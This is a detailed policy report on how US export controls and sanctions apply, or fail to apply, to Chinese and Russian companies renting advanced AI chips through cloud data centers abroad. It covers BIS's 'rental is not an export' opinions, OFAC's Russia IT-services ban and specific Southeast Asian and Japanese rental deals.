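# Sanctions and Export Controls as Ways to Restrict Cloud Computing for Adversary States

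## Renting AI chips by cloud, and the laws that could restrict it

Cloud computing means renting computing power over the internet from the company that owns or operates the machines. In its most basic form, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent machines and install their own software on them. Businesses use IaaS to store files, stream video, run financial simulations and train artificial intelligence models. Training a model can take thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks.

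US companies design nearly all of those chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that US companies accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent. Since October 2022 the US government has required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, because it was concerned that they would speed up Chinese military and surveillance work. It loosened the rule in January 2026 for one older Nvidia chip, the H200, but Nvidia still may not sell China its next and more powerful generation, Blackwell. Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips, and several did so on a large scale.

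Several parts of the US government have powers that could stop adversary states from renting AI chips by cloud. The Commerce Department runs export controls, the Treasury runs sanctions, the president can issue executive orders, and Congress can pass new laws. Officials and legislators have used or proposed all of these tools for cloud services or for AI, mainly against China but also against Russia. Existing statutes often fit chip rentals poorly because their drafters were thinking mostly of goods, know-how and money, and a rental moves none of these in the usual way.

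### Who owns, who runs and who rents

Sometimes one company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, buys the chips, runs the data center that houses them and sells time on them. In Southeast Asia, several parties often share this work. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal article (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and installed them in a data center in Malaysia. One investor, a director at a Malaysian family office, put in $5 million in January 2025 and recalled being advised to move fast "before the rules tighten up."

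In such an arrangement, the fund owns the chips, a data-center operator can supply the floor space, power and cooling, and the Chinese company only rents the chips and has no part in buying them. A broker may also sit between the Chinese company and the owner, so that the owner's contract is with someone other than the company whose engineers will use the chips.

Those engineers can stay in Shanghai. They log in over the network, upload their program and training data, and send commands. The chips stay in Malaysia and do the computation. The engineers get back measurements while the training runs and, at the end, the trained model, which is a large file of numbers. Lawyers and officials call this remote access, meaning the use of a chip or server over a network by someone who never takes possession of it.

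Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data for building AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the news agency AFP summarized in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The only objects that crossed a border were ordinary storage drives, and they were leaving China.

A supplier also keeps control of a chip for longer by renting it out than by selling it. Once a chip has reached a buyer in China, the seller has little hold over it. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that a cloud provider can in principle reduce or cut off a customer's access in real time. Providers know how much computing each customer uses because they meter it for billing, but they are much less sure what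 it is used for. They generally say that they do not look into their customers' workloads, partly for privacy reasons, although Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that they have the technical means. If a broker signed the contract, the provider may not know who is using the chips either.

### A data center abroad or one inside the United States

A Chinese company looking for Nvidia chips can rent them from data centers in a third country, such as Malaysia or Japan, or in the United States. Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds solid evidence of rentals in third countries. There is little public evidence of rentals inside the United States, and Tan says only that they are probably happening. Tan attributes the difference to Chinese companies knowing that Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the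 United States, where the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it obtain foreigners' data from US cloud providers. That is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and rentals inside the United States may be going unreported.

The government can also control the two routes at different points. Sending Nvidia chips to Malaysia is an export, and where that export needs a license, the government can set conditions on users, locations, and records. Tang and Tran report that the licenses available since January 2026 for H200 sales to China already require the seller to disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorized ones. The specialists their institute consulted called this kind of control over foreign data centers "quite doable."

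When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in the United States, nothing is exported, so there is no export license to which the government could attach conditions. Tan notes that this is true even when the buyer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring remote access to chips in both US and foreign data centers under export control law. Tan expects that if Washington restricted only the foreign data centers, some Chinese customers would turn to the US ones.

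### The rentals on record

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up building AI for finance and health, got the use of Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in total, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Aivres had already found INF Tech as a customer to rent the chips, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after that contract was signed. The machines were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

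Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the US government has blacklisted over suspected military work, reportedly owns part of Aivres, though Aivres does not publish its ownership. As an American company, Aivres could still buy from Nvidia. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly sat in on the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls, and lawyers told the paper that the deal was legal.

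Tan judges 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing leading model, but far too few to train a new one. That limit does not apply to the rentals by China's largest technology companies.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is reportedly the customer in a deal to rent Nvidia chips from Datasection, a small listed company in Tokyo. The deal is usually reported as $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, but Datasection's notices to shareholders describe a more complicated arrangement. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), dated July, announced that the company was buying 5,000 B200s for a data center in Osaka and had a customer for it at $135 million a year, or $406 million over three years. If that customer uses all 5,000 chips around the clock, the price is about $3.10 per chip per hour.

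A larger contract followed in October 2025, worth $800 million over three years, for a data center in Sydney. The $1.2 billion figure in press reports is the sum of the two contracts. But Datasection revised the Sydney deal on December 19. It told shareholders in its *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) that it would install the newer B300 chip there instead of the B200, and that the customer would now pay $891 million over three years plus a one-off $74 million to set up a cluster for the customer's exclusive use. The two contracts now total about $1.37 billion, and only the 5,000 chips in Osaka are B200s.

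Datasection has never named the customer, beyond calling it one of the world's largest cloud providers. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as Tencent and wrote, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, that it had contracted for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell processors. Barron's also named Tencent. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no," Asianet Newsable reports. The identification therefore rests on anonymous sources, though two newspapers made it and it fits Tencent's later public statements. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies that had "started leasing or building capacities outside of China" would have less advanced computing power, and that training of Tencent's next models would probably suffer. *Chinese tech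 firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, covers those remarks.

The contracts also involve a third party, NowNaw Japan, through which Datasection deals with its customer. NowNaw Japan was founded in October 2022, has capital of 10 million yen (about $70,000), and is mostly owned by its director. Nothing in the notices suggests that this arrangement is improper, but anyone checking only Datasection's immediate counterparty would find a Japanese firm.

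Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The two people said that training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Typically, the Chinese company leases a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. A data-center operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant," and the report likewise describes it as legal. The Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion Rule to narrow this gap in the export controls, but the Trump administration dropped the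 rule in 2025.

Renting chips abroad did not suit every purpose. Chinese companies are not allowed to send private data out of the country, so they have to train a model in China if a Chinese client wants it adapted to the client's own records. For inference, which is answering users' requests, the companies were increasingly using Chinese chips. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US bans.

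Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (March 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a ByteDance plan to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips, more than fifteen times the number in Jakarta, and the hardware could cost over $2.5 billion. Aolani's supplier was Aivres, the California server maker that had also supplied Indosat.

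These deals are part of a wider market. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, and writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. ABC News reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The estimate predates the November rule, so it is no longer a forecast, but it shows how much computing power was at stake. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

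### Export controls follow the item, sanctions follow the parties

An export control requires a company to get a license before sending certain items abroad, or before sending any item abroad for certain uses or to certain users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on commercial goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS this power, and BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

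Under the EAR, an export can need a license because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. A Blackwell server bound for Shanghai needs one because of its destination. The same server bound for Osaka needs one if the buyer is headquartered in China or is on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties. This is why the owners in the rentals above are Indonesian, Japanese or otherwise non-Chinese. Tencent could not have bought the Osaka machines itself without a license, even if it had promised to leave them in Japan.

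Export controls continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Indosat is an Indonesian company and is not generally bound by US law, but it would still need a license from BIS to ship its racks on to China. This reach is a great strength of export controls on hardware. The controls are harder to apply to the cloud because the tenant receives no hardware, and BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export.

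Sanctions prohibit dealing with a country, a sector of its economy, or a named person or company. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, and most are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and then block or forbid a very wide range of transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

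To comply with OFAC sanctions, a company has to find out who its customer is, who owns the customer, and whether any of them or their country falls under one of OFAC's programs. What the company is selling matters much less. Blocking sanctions, the most severe form, freeze the target's property and bar US persons from almost all dealings with it. A US person is, roughly, a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or anyone in the United States. Dealings include services, so apart from some exemptions in the statute, an American cloud provider can't sell a blocked company chips or time on them, whether or not computing time counts as an "item" under export controls.

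Sanctions are also limited by who the parties are. In the case of the Jakarta racks, BIS would examine the shipment from Aivres to Indosat, while OFAC would examine the lease between Indosat, an Indonesian company, and INF Tech, a Chinese company that is not under sanctions. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech is a US person, although INF Tech's founder is.

### Where executive orders get their force

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, though news reports often treat it as a separate kind of law alongside sanctions and export controls. It can only use powers the president already has. The Supreme Court settled this in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order for the secretary of commerce to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution supported it. The Constitution gives Congress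 the power to regulate foreign commerce, so a president who wants to restrict trade in technology needs authority from an act of Congress, usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

In an order of this kind, the president finds a threat and either declares an emergency or relies on one already declared. The order then sets out what is forbidden, or who may forbid it, and directs a department to write the rules. For sanctions that department is the Treasury, but it can also be Commerce. In 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to give the commerce secretary power to block purchases of telecommunications and computing equipment from foreign adversaries.

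IEEPA has even been the legal basis for the whole export control system. Congress let the earlier export control statute lapse in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the EAR in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it annually, until ECRA gave BIS a permanent statute. The president can therefore assign an executive order on cloud computing to either department, and in both cases the order's legal strength depends on how far IEEPA extends.

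## Why Commerce held that renting computing power is not an export

In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to companies that had begun to sell computing power over the internet. The applicant, whom BIS did not name publicly, said that customers used these services to store data or run programs on their own data, and that the provider could not see what a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied on January 13 with an advisory opinion, which is an agency's view of how its rules apply to the facts one applicant has described. The four-page opinion remained the basis of US policy on chip rentals until November 2026.

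### A service, and no item

The applicant first asked whether the EAR cover computing power when the provider sends the customer no software or technology. BIS answered that they do not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The EAR regulate those three kinds of item, and "technology" means know-how such as plans, manuals and instructions. BIS accepted the applicant's description of computing power as a service. It did not base its answer on how powerful the machines were or what a customer might achieve with them.

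A provider could still become an exporter if it also supplied the customer with software that was not publicly available or with an unpublished manual on how to use the system. The EAR would then cover the software or manual, but not the computing power.

BIS also considered who exports the results, which in the case of AI training would be the finished model. It concluded that the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of taking the data out of the country. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad is not the exporter either. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on cloud users instead of providers. That is true for American customers, but BIS identified no exporter when, for example, a customer in Shanghai uses a server in Virginia.

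BIS added that because the service was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But BIS warned that serving certain countries or persons might require a license from the Treasury.

Another of BIS's answers shows that it was already regulating remote use through a license exception, which lets companies export an item without applying for a license if they meet set conditions. The exception for computers, called APP, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, in person or over a network. BIS said that this condition still applied when the machine's new owner used it to sell a cloud service. It waived the condition only for clouds that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That waiver was reasonable for the clouds the applicant had described, but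 it would not obviously cover a cluster like the one Datasection agreed to set up in Sydney for one customer's exclusive use. The 2009 opinion therefore left BIS some room to control rentals through conditions on exported hardware.

### The same answer for software in 2014

BIS lists a second cloud opinion, from January 2011, on deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. In September 2014 another applicant asked whether the 2009 reasoning also applied to an online store whose customers use software on the store's servers and never download it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) held that it did, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Companies could not freely export the applicant's type of encryption software to some foreign governments,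 but BIS saw no basis for requiring a license if those governments used it on a server in the United States.

BIS also held that a company could send the same software to a private firm abroad under an existing license exception, and that the firm could run the store from its own country. If a foreign government used the software there, that would not be a reexport. The later chip rentals in Southeast Asia have the same structure. The item goes lawfully to a private company in a third country, and a customer who would have needed a license to receive it uses it over a network.

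*Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a practitioner's comment on Export Law Blog, pointed out at the time that the foreign user works with the program just as if it were on a local hard drive. BIS's distinction has some substance for software, because a user who never gets a copy cannot pass it on or keep using it after the provider closes the account. Someone who rents a chip likewise cannot resell it or take it apart. But the United States restricts AI chips mainly because of what people compute with them, and a renter can do nearly all of the same computing as an owner.

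### A listed company could rent what it could not buy

A Shanghai company on BIS's Entity List needed a license to buy an Nvidia server, but it could legally rent a thousand of them without one because the owner did not send it any item. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2023 analysis that all the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users had this limit. It cited a press report that at least one "problematic actor in China" was already using controlled chips through a cloud provider.

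BIS widened the difference between buying and renting when it tightened the chip rules in October 2023. From November 17, 2023, the license requirement for advanced chips also covered purchases in third countries by companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, but not rentals there. Some exporters later wondered whether this requirement had survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had.

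The October 2023 rule placed no restrictions on IaaS providers, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). But BIS invited public comments on the risks associated with these providers, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* (2023) reports. Baker McKenzie (2023) adds that BIS asked in particular about customers who use clouds to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The comment period closed on December 18, 2023.

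BIS could have revised its 2009 position on what counts as an export, since that position was its own interpretation. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says BIS still does not read its authority as covering cloud services, which is why some in Congress want to amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

### When BIS can forbid a service

Section 744.6 of the EAR gives BIS a separate power over what US persons do, whether or not they export anything. BIS drew attention to these rules in 2009. US persons then needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed that selling cloud computing counted as such a service.

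Congress gave these controls a permanent basis in ECRA in 2018. According to BIS, the activities that the statute covers include work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. BIS added the last of these to section 744.6 in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). That category covers only the intelligence arm of a foreign military, such as the Intelligence Bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, and not the rest of the armed forces or the police.

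In December 2022 Congress expanded BIS's authority to cover US persons' support for "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" in general. BIS's July 2024 proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have used part of that authority to control support for military users, military production and intelligence agencies. But when BIS issued guidance on AI training ten months later, it still relied on the older rules about weapons and military intelligence.

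Section 744.6 has two other limits. It requires a US person to get a license from BIS only if the Treasury, State or Energy Department does not already regulate the activity. And a US provider's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a US person, although any Americans who work for or manage it are.

Whether a license is required then depends on what the US person knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" means being certain or nearly certain of a fact, or having "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." A provider that has good reason to think its customer is designing missiles can't defend itself by saying that nobody confirmed it. BIS also forbids companies to "self-blind," or avoid information so that they won't need a license.

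Cloud providers often have no such awareness, however. In 2008 the applicant told BIS that the provider could not see customers' programs, and BIS did not tell the provider to look. The due diligence duties in the EAR apply to companies that export items, not to service providers. A provider that deliberately avoids learning about a suspicious customer risks liability, but one that sells to thousands of customers and asks none of them about their work probably does not "know" anything that would trigger section 744.6. BIS did not say in 2009 where the line between the two lies.

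### CSET's two goals for cloud controls

In 2023, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, jointly examined how far these powers would let BIS achieve two possible goals. One was to keep every user located in China from accessing advanced AI chips through the cloud. The other was to stop US providers from selling any cloud service, on any chip, in support of China's military, security and intelligence services.

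CSET judged the first goal infeasible under the rules of the time. BIS "arguably" had the statutory authority to extend section 744.6 to any service that used advanced chips for a customer in China, but the extended rule would cover only sales that involved a US person. Even sales from a data center in the United States might not be covered. CSET gave the example of a Tencent Cloud data center in San Francisco, which would count as a US person. BIS could probably have restricted its sales to China only if the sales team was based in the United States or American employees knew who was using the chips. CSET thought the second condition was unlikely to be met.

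A foreign provider could avoid the control by taking US persons off its China sales team. No other country had a comparable control on its own citizens, so allies could not have closed the gap without overhauling their export laws. American companies, being US persons themselves, could not avoid the control this way and would have lost business to foreign competitors. Chinese customers might also have made up for much of the lost computing power by renting more of the weaker chips that US rules did not cover.

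The second goal looked more workable to CSET, partly because it concerned fewer customers and partly because the law was clearer. Section 744.6 already covered weapons and military intelligence, and the amendment of December 2022 gave BIS explicit authority over the rest. A US citizen employed by Baidu Cloud in Beijing who knowingly sells computing power to the Chinese military's Intelligence Bureau already needs a BIS license. So does a US citizen at OVHcloud, a French provider, who knowingly serves a customer designing nuclear explosives in China, even if the data center is in Indonesia. If no US person takes part in OVHcloud's sale, section 744.6 does not cover it.

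But the second goal is harder on the provider in one respect, because the provider has to find out what its customer does and for whom. The first goal requires it to establish where the customer is and which chips the customer is using. CSET thought it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company was purely commercial, because Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make civilian technology serve the armed forces too. Countries would also disagree about which companies were complicit in military or security work.

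In 2023 US providers did not have to collect either kind of information. BIS could have penalized a provider only after discovering that the provider had known whom it was serving. CSET therefore expected both controls to be ineffective until the government required know-your-customer checks. CSET's preference for the second goal is persuasive as a judgment about legal authority and harm to ordinary trade, but it gives little reason to think that such a rule would have caught many military users.

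Nvidia chips stay subject to the EAR abroad, so their exporter can need a license because of what a foreign data center will do with them. CSET's claim that US persons were the "only legal hook" in the EAR for controlling the cloud was therefore too narrow. BIS turned to this use of chip licensing two years later.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

BIS (2025) published a policy statement on May 13 that it described as "an update to previous advisory opinions." BIS did not withdraw the view that a rental is a service, but it said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so a license might be necessary in three situations.

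The first is a sale of chips to a cloud provider that the seller knows will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of these countries. The second is a change in which chips already abroad pass to a new user or are put to a new use of that kind. The third is any support by a US person for such training, such as working on it under contract. A foreign cloud provider's own dealings could come under the EAR even with no American on the sales team, because the chips were subject to the EAR.

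Only someone who knew that the model itself would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose needed a license. Knowing that the tenant was Chinese was not enough. This helps explain why lawyers could call the Jakarta rental legal even though Aivres itself had found the Chinese tenant, INF Tech, which said that it did no military research. Only the November 2026 rule requires a license to supply chips for large rentals to Chinese companies regardless of the model's purpose. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the rule as narrowing BIS's old position without entirely upending it.

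In practice, companies had to be more careful than the condition suggests. Morrison Foerster advised in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that training an AI model for a Chinese customer was itself a red flag, and that a company that ignored it might give BIS grounds to act.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, lists eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions. Many of the red flags concern ordinary smuggling, such as a buyer with a residential address who orders more chips than one person could use, a company with almost no presence online, or a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022. Two are about data centers. A seller should be suspicious if a data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers,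 since the chips may be going somewhere else. It should also be suspicious if a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Given these warnings, sellers are advised to find out when a customer was incorporated and who ultimately owns it, and to obtain a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. They are also advised to get a written statement from the data center about its equipment and authorized user, preferably backed by a site visit or independent audit. Data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny because they could supply enough computing power for substantial AI training.

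BIS also suggested that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they were not giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to advanced chips for AI training. The suggested wording was broader than the license requirement because it had no exception for civilian models. A data center that lawfully gave a Chinese company this access could not truthfully sign the attestation, and BIS told sellers that refusing to sign might be a red flag.

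A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that these documents were guidance and "not official rules." But BIS also said that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies if the models could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs." Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could reach companies that had no "knowledge" in the legal sense, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares the threat to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealings that US law does not otherwise govern. The threat was more serious for data center owners, who have to keep buying American chips, than for their Chinese tenants, who could go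 on renting even if BIS listed them.

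## Treasury's ban on IT and cloud services to Russia

In 2009, BIS told a cloud provider that computing power was a service and therefore outside its rules, but warned that some sales might still need a license from the Treasury, whose sanctions can forbid services directly. Since September 2024, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has barred Americans from selling certain IT and cloud services to customers in Russia. Anyone drafting a sanction on cloud computing for China would probably start from this ban, although the ban does not cover most rentals of bare computing power.

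### How a law about property covers services

The ban rests on IEEPA, whose main grant of power concerns money and property and does not mention services. *International Emergency Economic Powers*, in the United States Code, lets the president prohibit transactions involving "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest," if the person or the property is under US jurisdiction.

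OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define "property" to include "services of any nature whatsoever" and contracts of every kind, along with bank deposits, ships, patents and leaseholds. An "interest" in property can be of any kind, direct or indirect. If an American cloud company agrees to rent servers to a firm in Moscow, the rental is a service, the agreement is a contract, and the Russian firm has an interest in both. The president can therefore forbid the deal even though the customer receives no item. IEEPA also lets the president issue regulations that define its terms, so OFAC can cite the statute as authority for this broad definition of "property".

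The president must declare a separate emergency for each new threat and report to Congress immediately and then every six months. President Biden declared the emergency over Russia in April 2021, ten months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for reasons including election interference, cyberattacks and the pursuit of dissidents abroad.

### An open-ended order and a two-page determination

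Biden built on that emergency in April 2022 with Executive Order 14071, the White House's *Prohibiting New Investment in and Certain Services to the Russian Federation* (2022). The order bars new American investment in Russia. According to OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), it also bars supplying anyone in Russia with "any category of services" that the Treasury secretary names after consulting the secretary of state. The services ban applies to anything supplied from the United States or by a US person anywhere in the world.

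The order lets the Treasury choose which services to ban, so it can extend the ban without going back to the president. It does so by issuing a determination, a short document that names the newly banned category. OFAC had named accounting and management consulting, quantum computing, and architecture and engineering before it added IT. It does not have to ask for public comments before issuing a determination because, in its view, the Russia sanctions involve foreign affairs and are exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure.

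OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), dated June 12, forbids two categories of services and took effect on September 12. The three-month delay was unusually long, according to the sanctions.org commentary *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*. The quantum computing ban had taken effect after one month.

The first category is IT consultancy and design. OFAC defines this in its FAQs as giving technical advice, such as which hardware to buy or how to secure a system, and designing, writing or adapting software for a client. For example, an American consultant may not help a Russian company choose new servers, and an American who works for a foreign firm may not design a Russian company's sales website. The category applies regardless of the kind of software or hardware the client uses.

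The second category is IT support and cloud-based services for only two groups of software. Enterprise management software comprises eight types of program for running a business, including those for resource planning, customer relations and supply chains. Design and manufacturing software comprises four types, including computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to draw parts and machines. OFAC defines cloud-based services as including "the delivery of software via the internet or over the cloud." Its main example is software as a service, where the customer uses a program that runs on the provider's machines.

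### Renting a bare server is mostly still legal

The cloud part of the ban does not seem to apply to a Russian laboratory that rents American graphics processors (GPUs) and installs its own training software, because the provider supplies neither enterprise management software nor design software. This conclusion depends on the determination's wording, since none of the examples in OFAC's FAQs on it concerns renting processors without software. One example does support the conclusion. OFAC says that a US company may sell a Russian company a cloud subscription to electronic health records software, which would be forbidden if the ban covered all paid cloud services.

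One complication is that OFAC defines cloud-based services by what they "include," so the term could cover more than the definition lists, and elsewhere OFAC mentions "associated services" as well as software. If a Russian manufacturer wanted to rent an American virtual machine to run its own copy of a CAD program, a cautious provider would probably refuse. Another complication is that large AI rentals often come with engineering help. Advice on integrating or securing a rented cluster would be IT consultancy, which is forbidden regardless of the software, so the Russian laboratory could rent the machines but get little help setting them up.

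Companies may also be more careful than the ban requires. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned in its *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) that cloud providers whose software was not on the list would probably still face questions from parties such as the banks that process their payments.

OFAC chose to make the 2024 ban narrower than the one it had imposed on quantum computing two years earlier. *Prohibitions Related to Certain Quantum Computing Services* (2022) banned quantum computing services to anyone in Russia, without limiting the ban to listed software. *OFAC FAQ 1084* defines these services to include infrastructure, web hosting and data processing when they are related to quantum computing. That comes close to a ban on renting a particular kind of computer. A determination covering "AI computing services" would not require a new interpretation of what IEEPA allows.

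### What OFAC left out on purpose

The IT determination has three exclusions. Americans may still serve an entity in Russia that a US person owns or controls. They may help to wind down or sell off an entity in Russia that has no Russian owner, so a foreign company can keep its systems running while it leaves the country. And they may provide services for software that the Commerce Department permits for export to Russia. If Commerce's rules do not apply to a program, OFAC asks whether Commerce would have authorized the export if the rules did apply.

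OFAC also wanted to keep ordinary Russians online. According to its FAQs, internet access, domain name services, virtual private networks and free public web applications such as email and spreadsheets remain legal. OFAC widened two general licenses, which are standing permissions that anyone can use without applying. General License 25 covers telecommunications and certain internet communication services, and General License 6 covers agricultural and medical transactions, including software updates for medical devices. IEEPA's exemption for information and informational materials also applies.

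### The customer has to be in Russia

The ban covers sales to any "person located in the Russian Federation," and OFAC does not count a company in a third country as one merely because Russians own it. In one of OFAC's examples, a US company provides cloud-based building-design software to a Russian company's subsidiary abroad. The sale is legal because the subsidiary has its own office, employees and business there and does not pass the software on.

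A US company may not sell to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary if someone in Russia ultimately receives the benefit, because OFAC then treats the sale as an indirect export. For example, the subsidiary may not be sold supply chain software if it intends to hand the software to its parent in Russia. A consulting company also may not serve the subsidiary under a contract that lets the parent's employees use the system and call for help with it. The ban therefore still applies when a customer in Russia buys through a shell company abroad, but the provider has to find out who is behind the account.

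The ban also does not cover foreign suppliers. A provider in Dubai can sell a Russian company the same service from its own data center without violating the determination, unless part of the service comes from the United States or a US person.

### Commerce controls the copy and the Treasury controls the service

On the day OFAC announced its ban, BIS announced an export control on the same twelve types of software. Cleary Gottlieb (2024) reports that the control took effect on September 16, four days after the Treasury's measure. It requires a license to send the software or its updates to Russia or Belarus. Most of the covered programs are ordinary business software that is subject to the EAR but can normally be exported without a license.

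The two measures cover different ways of getting the same program. If a Russian factory buys an off-the-shelf copy of a CAD program, OFAC does not count the sale as IT consultancy, but BIS requires a license for the copy. If the factory uses the program through a browser, it never receives a copy, so under BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts no software is exported. OFAC's ban on cloud-based services covers that sale. The agencies did not give this as their reason for dividing the work, but BIS would have had difficulty restricting both kinds of sale without abandoning its opinion.

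OFAC's ban excludes software that Commerce has authorized, so a company with a BIS license for a program does not need a second license from OFAC to support it. Unlike the BIS control, OFAC's ban does not apply to Belarus.

The agencies had already worked this way in 2022, when, according to the law firm Steptoe, OFAC banned quantum services to reinforce new BIS controls on quantum computing equipment. In both cases, the government could restrict a technology as an item and as a service without a new law from Congress.

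### Europe went on to ban GPU rentals

The United Kingdom has barred its nationals and companies from providing IT consultancy and design services to persons "connected with Russia" since December 2022. As of late 2024, Cleary Gottlieb found no similar British ban on enterprise management and design software.

The European Union banned IT consultancy for Russian companies in October 2022 and added a ban on enterprise and design software in December 2023, including software delivered through the cloud. Like the American measure, these bans did not cover computing power itself. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of FAQs, confirms that cloud services in general are not IT consultancy.

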